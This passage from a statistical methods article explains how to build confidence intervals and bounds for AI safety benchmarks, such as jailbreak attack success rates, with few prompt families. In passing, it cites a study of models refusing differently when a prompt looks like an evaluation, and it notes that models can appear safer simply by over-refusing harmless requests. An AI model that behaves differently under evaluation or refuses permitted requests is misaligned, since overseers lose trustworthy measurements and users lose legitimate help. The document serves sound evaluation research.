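Without shared prompts, there is no obvious way to pair one model's families with another's. An analyst could pair them arbitrarily and run a sign-change test, but the result would depend on the pairing. Hagemann reanalyzed a school experiment by Angrist and Lavy that had 15 treated and 17 untreated schools. The sign-change test found a positive effect at the 5% level in 425 of 1,000 random pairings.

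Hagemann's own method shuffles all the cluster estimates between the two samples and compares the real difference in means with the shuffled ones. An ordinary permutation test assumes that the estimates have the same distribution, so it can fail if some clusters are much noisier. Hagemann corrects for this by using a stricter significance level. For a two-sided 5% test with eight clusters in each sample, the p-value in either direction must be at most 1.5% instead of 2.5%. With six clusters in each sample it must be at most 0.4%, and with fewer than six in either sample the test isn't available at that level. Hagemann found these levels by a simulated search over many patterns of variance, which is good evidence, but not proof, that they are strict enough.

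Hagemann also compared five methods in a simulated policy study with six treated and six untreated clusters. Some clusters had 20 times the standard deviation of the others. The table shows how often each one-sided 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis. For the sign-change test, Hagemann assumed that the researcher had fixed the pairs in advance.

| Noisy clusters out of 12 | Grouped t-test (two-sample) | Adjusted permutation | Clustered errors with t cut-off | Wild cluster bootstrap | Sign-change |
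|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 6.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 7.9% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| 7 | 4.8% | 3.6% | 7.4% | 6.3% | 4.4% |

The grouped t-test's rate of rejecting a true null hypothesis stays close to or below 5% throughout, but the test loses a lot of power when only one cluster is noisy. In that case, for one moderately large effect, it rejected the false null hypothesis 31% of the time, compared with 55% for the permutation test and 60% for the sign-change test. With five noisy clusters, the rates were 9%, 7% and 12%. The two regression-based methods reject a true null hypothesis only modestly too often, even with such extreme differences in noise.

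In other simulations, Hagemann compared only the grouped t-test and the permutation test. With normal errors, neither test was always more powerful. With heavy-tailed errors from a Cauchy distribution, the permutation test had more power in every setting. This is a reason to prefer the permutation test for unbounded measures, such as an agent's financial losses, when two agents have faced different tasks and each has at least six independent groups.

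### Mixed models and Bayesian models

A mixed model splits each score into an overall average, a random family effect and noise. When families are the same size, the standard analysis of variance for this model again gives a squared standard error of s²/q with q − 1 degrees of freedom, so it reproduces the grouped t-test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* proves related results for comparisons of language models. The paired test is an exact special case of its model, and so are clustered estimators if a matching assumption holds.

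A mixed model can do more than estimate one average. It can compare many AI models at once, or include separate effects for attacks and requests when every request is tried with every attack. But it relies on more assumptions than the grouped t-test, such as equal variances for all family effects, and these are hard to check in a benchmark with eight families.

A Bayesian version adds a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of the unknown quantities is before the analyst sees the data. HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, takes this approach. If the family scores are normal and the prior is the standard uninformative one for their mean and variance, the 95% Bayesian interval has the same endpoints as the grouped t interval. Other priors narrow or widen the interval, depending on how much variation between families they imply.

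Bowyer and colleagues tested a Bayesian model designed for yes/no scores. Each family has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ and concentration d. A large d means the families are nearly alike, and the intraclass correlation is ρ = 1/(1 + d). In simulations with clustered questions and as few as three items, this was the only method they tried whose intervals had the right coverage at every sample size.

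The comparison favours the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same model and priors that they used to analyse it. They repeated the simulations with true values of θ that didn't match the prior, and coverage remained close to ideal. However, they always drew d, which controls how much families differ, from its assumed distribution. The simulations therefore don't show what happens when the prior for d is wrong, and d is hard to estimate from a few families.

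Their prior for d is an exponential distribution with mean 1, which implies a typical ρ of about 0.6 and only about a 1 in 8,000 chance that ρ is below 0.1. Applied to Model A's eight families, it produces a median estimate of about 18% and an interval from roughly 9% to 37%, even though the observed average is 10%. The eight rates alone suggest a ρ of around 0.1, but eight numbers are too few to outweigh such a strong prior. If families differed as much as the prior implies, a benchmark of eight could easily have missed some very successful attacks, so under the model the true average is probably higher than the observed one.

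An evaluator who suspects that a benchmark has missed dangerous attacks may want a prior like this. The model also gives an interval of sensible width when every family scores zero, a case in which the t-test and the bootstrap both fail. But the extra caution comes from the prior, not the data, and a prior concentrated on small differences between families would produce false confidence in the same way. With few families, a Bayesian analysis should report the prior for the differences between them and show how the interval changes under other reasonable priors.

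### Borrowing the correlation from earlier evaluations

Earlier results on similar prompts can provide the missing information about how much families differ. Qiu estimated ρ from separate data and multiplied the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. The separate data were the same model's answers to variants of 15 other questions for GSM-Symbolic, and ten other AI systems' results on the same tasks for SWE-bench.

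| 95% intervals | Ordinary | Cluster bootstrap | Borrowed ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 templates, average success | about 50% | 85% | 93% |
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 templates, success at least once in 16 attempts | not reported | not reported | 76% |
| SWE-bench, tasks from one repository | 83% | 0% | about 95% |

For average scores, the borrowed correlation restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the GSM-Symbolic samples with few templates, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench. It did much worse when the score was the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, with coverage of only 85% even with 20 templates. Qiu suggests that the small pilot estimated ρ poorly for this score, and that the simple formula may leave out features of the sampling plan that matter more here. A safety evaluator who counts a request as broken if any of 16 attempts succeeds is using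 the same kind of score, and would probably also get low coverage.

Coverage also depended on the size of the pilot. With six pilot questions, coverage for ten templates was 90% for the average and 61% for success in 16 attempts. With 24 questions, it was 93% and 82%. On SWE-bench, though, earlier results from just three systems worked about as well as results from 20.

With ten families, borrowing the correlation doesn't give a much narrower interval than a grouped t-test. Qiu's adjusted intervals on the ten-template samples extended about 18 points to either side of the score, and a t-test on ten equally variable templates would give about 20. But with two SWE-bench repositories, the t interval would extend about 90 points to either side on average, compared with roughly 18 for the adjusted interval. With one repository, the t-test can't produce an interval.

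The main danger is that the new model's ρ may differ from that of the models used to estimate it. If an evaluator borrows a ρ of 0.05 for Model A when the true value is 0.1, then with 100 prompts per family the standard error is 26% too small, and a 95% interval contains the true score only about 85% of the time. Errors of this size are plausible, given how much ρ varied between systems on SWE-bench. Qiu says the SWE-bench predictions suit a typical system rather than each individual one. Safety training could easily change ρ, for instance by blocking some attacks completely and leaving others untouched.

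### What no method can do with large families

Kojevnikov and Song (2023), in *Some Impossibility Results for Inference with Cluster Dependence with Large Clusters*, proved that a better formula can't remove these difficulties. Their first result is that when the data form a single cluster and the researcher knows nothing about the dependence within it, no test can both keep its false rejection rate at the stated level and reliably detect that the mean differs from a given value, however many observations there are.

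The proof uses a very weak shared error that is almost impossible to detect. In a family of m items, it creates a correlation of at most 1/m between any two of them. With 100 prompts, the correlation is only 0.01, but it doubles the variance of the family's average. The error moves all the scores together, so the data look just as they would if the scores were independent and the true rate were slightly different.

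Kojevnikov and Song prove that two large clusters are enough for such a test, provided that the clusters are independent and their averages are approximately normal. They do this by constructing an Ibragimov-Müller t-test. The result holds in the limit as the clusters grow, but a real test with two families would still have very little power.

Their second result concerns the variance. If even one cluster makes up a substantial share of the data, no method can estimate the variance of the overall average with an error that shrinks to zero as the data grow. Such an estimate is possible only if

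(n₁/n)² + (n₂/n)² + … → 0,

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the cluster sizes and n is their total. For eight equal families this sum stays at 1/8, no matter how many prompts each family contains.

Clustered standard errors with a normal cut-off rely on such an estimate, so they can't be reliable in general with a few large families. The grouped t-test doesn't need one. Kojevnikov and Song also note that a valid test becomes possible if the researcher knows an upper limit on the variance. This is why a borrowed ρ can work with a single repository. An assumption replaces the information missing from the data, so the interval's reliability depends on that assumption.

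### Direct evidence from language model evaluations

No published study appears to apply the grouped t-test to language model scores or to compare its coverage with that of other methods on such data. The closest simulations, by Qiu and by Bowyer and colleagues, didn't include the test.

Bowyer and colleagues tried ordinary t intervals for comparing two models on separate questions, but applied them to individual yes/no items rather than family scores. These intervals had better coverage than those using the normal cut-off. They still judged the t intervals useless for very small samples, where the width exceeded 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A grouped t-test with two or three families would often have the same problem.

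The closest published practice to the grouped t-test is in *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological mimicry in language models. It averages the model outputs for each combination of topic and country and runs paired t-tests on these averages. The same topic appears under several countries, so the averages may not be independent. As a check, the study recalculates the standard errors clustered by topic, and its main conclusions don't change. Using one average per topic would have removed any dependence due to shared topics but left fewer groups.

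Two other studies show how much correcting for few clusters changes real results. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) clusters its data by 22 tasks, each with several paraphrases, runs and languages. Its main effect had a p-value of 0.0002 with the usual normal approximation and 0.0018 with the wild cluster bootstrap. Using a t distribution with 21 degrees of freedom would have given about 0.001, which accounts for most of the change.

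*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) is closer to safety testing. It tests whether models refuse more or less often when a prompt looks like part of an evaluation, and whether further training of the base model changes this. It has 840 responses per model but only 20 underlying items. For one comparison of refusals, the clustered standard error gave a p-value of 0.050, while resampling whole items gave 0.062. Using a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom for the clustered result gives about 0.065. The main analysis is a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on 20 paired item scores, which, like the grouped t-test, reduces each cluster to a single number. The plan is to make the clustered regression the main analysis only once there are at least 480 items.

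## Which safety claims can the result support?

A grouped t-test works best for showing that one model fails less often than another on the kinds of attack a benchmark samples. With stronger assumptions, it can also show that a model's average failure rate is below a threshold. It cannot show that a model never fails, resists the most dangerous attack, or will be safe in deployment. Simple calculations on the same prompt families can put limits on some of those claims.

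### "Model B fails less often than Model A"

The method is strongest for comparing two models, because their scores can be paired. In the example with eight attack families, Model B's average advantage was 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 6.6. Because this is an average, Model B may still be weaker than Model A against some attacks.

Model B did better on all eight families. But if Model A were safer on 31% of all families, Model B would still do better on all eight randomly chosen families with probability (1 − 0.31)⁸, or about 5%. We therefore can't rule out, at the 5% level, that Model A is safer on nearly a third of attack families.

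Skewed differences can still lead to the wrong conclusion about which model is safer if the benchmark misses the few attacks that work much better against the new model. Maple and colleagues expect developers to configure more systems to refuse prompts with known jailbreak characteristics, which would help mainly against the attack families that a benchmark is likely to contain. Comparing the models on attacks that neither developer has seen gives better evidence.

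The two scores must also measure the same quantity. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method generated 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful one, while the second generated a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. A grouped t-test on such scores could find a large gap in every prompt family, even if the gap came only from counting success differently for the two methods.

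The choice of groups limits which claims the jailbreak benchmark can support. Its attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 7.57 points on average, and a grouped t-test on the changes in the eleven hazards gives an interval from 3.9 to 11.2 points. This supports a claim about the eight systems tested, under these attacks and averaged over hazards like these. It doesn't show that jailbreaks make open-weight models in general less safe, which would require a test with systems as the groups. The three smaller systems had an average increase of about 21 points, which implies an average change of about −0.5 for the five larger ones. In a test grouped by system, this difference alone makes the standard error at least 3.9 points, so the t-statistic is at most 1.9, below the cut-off of 2.36.

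Even comparing models requires many prompts when failures are rare. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model, assuming independent prompts and a one-sided 5% test. The largest of the eight suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

Some safety grades are comparisons too. On the AILuminate scale published by MLCommons, a system is "Good" if it produces between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system, and "Fair" above 1.5 times. If Model B were the reference, Model A's ratio would be 10/6.375 = 1.57, so its grade would be "Fair". To test a ratio c, an evaluator can calculate

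A_j − c × B_j

in each family, where A_j and B_j are the two models' rates, and run a t-test on whether these values average zero. The ratios that the test doesn't reject run from 1.49 to 1.91, so the data don't quite rule out a grade of "Good".

### "The failure rate is below a threshold"

For this claim the evaluator needs only an upper limit. With eight groups, the one-sided 5% cut-off is 1.895, so the 95% upper limit for Model A is

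10% + 1.895 × 3.62% = 16.9%.

The evaluator can claim that the average attack success rate is below 17%, but not that it is below 15%, because the one-sided test against 15% gives a p-value of about 0.10. The earlier test did not reject the developer's promised rate of 5%, but that isn't evidence that the developer kept the promise. The upper confidence limit would have to be below 5% to show that.

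The theorem covers a one-sided 5% test only up to 14 groups. With more groups, the evaluator can use the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval, which is 18.6% here. Both limits are probably too low for Model A because its rates are skewed to the right.

An upper limit that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution is much higher. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of independent values between 0 and 1, gives a 95% upper limit of

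X̄ + √(ln 20/(2q)),

or 53% for Model A. The gap between 17% and 53% shows how much of the certainty comes from assuming that the family rates are roughly normal. Bringing Hoeffding's limit to within ten points of the average would take 150 families.

Threshold claims also depend on the judge's accuracy, since there is no second model to cancel its errors. If the true rate is α, the expected measured rate is

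(share of harmful responses caught) × α + (share of harmless responses flagged) × (1 − α).

If the judge misses 30% of harmful responses in every family and never flags a harmless one, Model A's upper limit rises from 16.9% to 24%.

A judge's error rates on a calibration sample may not hold for the whole benchmark. In Maple and colleagues' calibration sample, the judge missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. With those error rates, the benchmark would have reported at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe, even if all of them had been safe. It reported 18.65% under attack, so the judge's error rates must have differed on the full benchmark. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise and consider the judge stable enough only for relative grades.

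### "No failures were seen"

The t-test is useless when every family scores zero, but an evaluator can use an exact binomial bound instead. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Suppose an evaluator draws ten families at random, runs 100 prompts from each and sees no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 25.9% if each family counts as one observation, but 0.3% if the 1,000 prompts are treated as independent.

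The bound of 0.3% applies to the fixed-benchmark target. If the ten families have failure rates p₁, …, p₁₀ and their prompts are independent draws from each family, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p₁)¹⁰⁰ × … × (1 − p₁₀)¹⁰⁰,

which is at most (1 − p̄)¹⁰⁰⁰, where p̄ is the average of the ten rates. So if p̄ were above 0.3%, a clean result would have a probability below 5%. This says nothing about families outside the benchmark.

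The 25.9% bound applies to the wider population of prompt families. It limits the share of families that would produce at least one failure in 100 prompts. It also limits the average failure rate, because a family with failure rate p produces at least one failure in 100 prompts with probability at least p. In the worst case, about a quarter of all families fail on every prompt and the sample happened to miss them. Ten times as many prompts from the same ten families would lower the bound for those families to 0.03% but leave the population bound at 25.9%. Lowering the population bound below 5% would require 59 families with no failures.

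The same approach works if a few families fail. With one failing family out of ten, the 95% upper bound on the share of failing families is 39%.

Whether an evaluator finds failures in a prompt family depends on how many responses they sample. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ran 5,694 safety prompts on two small open-weight models, first with five responses per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150. For one model, 790 of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in the first run failed at least once in the second. For the other, 214 of 5,610 did. A report of no failures should therefore state the number of responses per prompt.

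### What a clean result is worth at each failure rate

A clean result says more about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur quantifies this by comparing two hypotheses, a failure rate of p and a rate half as high. A result with no failures in n independent trials shifts the odds between them by a factor of

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

The table gives the number of independent, failure-free trials needed to support several kinds of claim. The figures for rates of 1% and below come from Kaur, and the others follow from the same formulas.

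| Claim | p = 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift toward the lower rate by a factor of 2 | 13 | 27 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with failure rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 29 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 43 | 89 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 86 | 178 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%, shifting the odds by a factor of 14. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones, so developers need other kinds of evidence for those.

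The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the evidence has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 clean trials at a rate of 1% and more than 92,000 at 0.01%.

These figures assume independent trials. For a claim about attacks in general, the evaluator has to count families, and p becomes the share of families that would fail. If ten families are tested and none fails, the odds favoring a 5% failure rate over a 10% rate rise by a factor of only 1.7. The jailbreak benchmark has eleven attacks and AILuminate has twelve hazard categories, both fewer than the smallest number in the table.

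Kaur applies the same reasoning to adaptive red teaming, in which an expert uses each response to choose the next prompt. A whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. One unsuccessful campaign can still be strong evidence of safety if such campaigns usually break unsafe models and rarely break safe ones. If the success rates are 90% against unsafe models and 10% against safe ones, a single failed campaign shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%. If the rates are 90% and 85%, the factor is only 1.5. Judging how strongly a failed campaign supports safety therefore requires the success rate against safe models as well as unsafe ones.

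### "The model is safe even in its worst family"

An average attack success rate cannot show how well a model resists the worst attack family. Model A's average is 10%, with an upper confidence limit of 16.9%, yet one of the eight families succeeds 34% of the time. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average over families, not the spread of success rates across individual families. Testing more families would narrow the interval without making the worst attack any less effective.

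Real averages also hide large differences. In the jailbreak benchmark, 18.65% of responses under attack were unsafe overall, but the rate was 35.7% for role-play and template attacks and 12.0% for the least successful category. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that failures were also concentrated in certain prompts. None of the three responses failed in 81.7% of prompt-model combinations, but several prompts failed all three times even though the category averages suggested high overall safety.

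For the eight families tested, an evaluator can calculate a separate one-sided 95% upper limit for each and report the highest. Family 8 had 34 successes in 100 prompts, which gives an upper limit of about 43%. The highest limit needs no correction for the number of families, because it can be too low only if the limit for the truly worst family is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Attacks outside the benchmark may be more successful than those in it. If the eight families and the next one are all random draws, the next one has a one in nine chance of being the most successful of the nine. The exact 95% confidence bound allows up to 31% of all families to have higher success rates than the 34% observed in family 8. An evaluator would need at least 59 families to say with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of all families are more successful than the most successful one found.

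### "The model is safe in deployment"

Benchmark families are rarely random samples of the attacks users will try. MLCommons takes its jailbreaks from published research, practitioner reports and community submissions. Its staff chose the seed prompts by screening several systems' responses and then checking whether the prompts could be turned into attacks. Maple and colleagues state that the seeds are not a random sample of each hazard. They also dropped one attack from the analysis because the judge couldn't evaluate it properly.

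It is unclear which way the resulting bias goes. Researchers tend to publish attacks that work, which would make a benchmark harder than typical misuse. But developers can train against published attacks, which would make the benchmark easier than new attacks. If an evaluator invents eight families, or uses the eight that were easiest to write, the t-test still produces an interval, but the interval may not estimate the average of any population.

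*Comparison requires valid measurement* recommends first defining the population through a threat model that specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals matter and what resources the attacker has. For example, an evaluator could list 200 known jailbreak templates and test a random sample of 30. The result would support a claim about the full list, but not about attacks missing from it.

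Without an assumption that links the benchmark to deployment, even a perfect score places no limit on how often the model will fail in use. Kaur argues that all the failures could come from requests that are very rare in the benchmark and very common in deployment. An assumption that covers only part of deployment still gives a limit, but a higher one. If 95% of real attacks come from the same population as Model A's eight families, and nothing is known about the other 5%, the upper limit rises from 16.9% to 0.95 × 16.9% + 5% = 21.1%. A limit of 0.3% would rise to 5.3%, and the unknown attacks would account for nearly all of it.

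Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of textual similarity, benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. The comparison doesn't measure how closely they resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could be used to do so.

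### Several models or metrics at once

Each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19.2% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, reduced this to 4.2%. On real results from six models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three afterwards.

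The correction raises the cut-off more when there are few groups. For six comparisons, the normal cut-off rises from 1.96 to 2.64, but the cut-off for eight groups rises from 2.36 to 3.64. For 15 comparisons, the eight-group cut-off is about 4.36. The difference between Models A and B (t = 2.86) would barely remain significant as one of two planned comparisons, but not as one of three. Such strict cut-offs also depend more on the normal approximation, which is least reliable far out in the tails.

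Hounyo and Kim note that the Ibragimov-Müller method tests one quantity at a time, so an evaluator has to run a separate test for each metric. Whether to correct for multiple testing depends on the claim. If a developer reports success when any of five metrics improves, the tests need a correction. If the claim requires every metric to pass, each test can use the full 5% level, because a single true failure makes the whole claim false.

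Safety claims often need at least two metrics. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found negative correlations between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a model can look safer simply by refusing more. To claim that Model B is safer without being less useful, the evaluator has to show that its attack success rate is lower and that its refusals of harmless requests have not risen by more than some margin, such as three points. A non-significant increase in refusals doesn't show that the rise is within the margin, because a test with eight groups can easily miss a large increase.

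### What a report should state

A reader can check a grouped t-test only if the report describes the groups and gives the estimate from each one. The table shows one way to report this for the comparison of Models A and B.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and target | Average difference in attack success rate over the population from which the families were drawn (wider-population target) |
| Groups | Eight attack families, one per group, with the source of each |
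| Number of groups, q | 8 |
| Data per group | 100 prompts, one response per prompt and model |
| Group estimates, in points | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 12 |
| Result | 3.6 points, 95% interval 0.6 to 6.6 |
| Level | 5%, two-sided, seven degrees of freedom |
| Shared sources of error | Any judge, seed requests or authors common to several groups |
| Other tests | Number of models and metrics compared, and any correction |
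| Grouping fixed in advance? | Yes or no, with the date of the plan |

The report should state the target because, as NIST points out, an evaluator who reports a single accuracy figure may leave it unclear which of two questions the figure answers. The report should also include the group estimates, which take up little space and let a reader see whether one family dominates, try another test or find the worst result.

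Kaur proposes a longer template for reporting red-team tests that found no failures. It includes the exact number of trials and failures in the same unit, the number of responses per prompt, the intraclass correlation, and upper bounds with and without an adjustment for related prompts. It also covers the smallest effect the evaluation was designed to detect, the attack method's success rates against known unsafe and acceptable models, and the results on attack families held back from development. With only eight or ten families, the intraclass correlation and the adjusted bound will be very imprecise, so evaluators should also report the number of families and the result from each.

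Existing guidance does not fully address which safety claims a result can support. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results.

Evaluators should record the grouping, the threshold and the planned comparisons before they see any scores. Kaur likewise recommends registering the harm categories and decision criteria in advance. Evaluators who chose the groups afterwards should say so and report the result for every grouping they considered.
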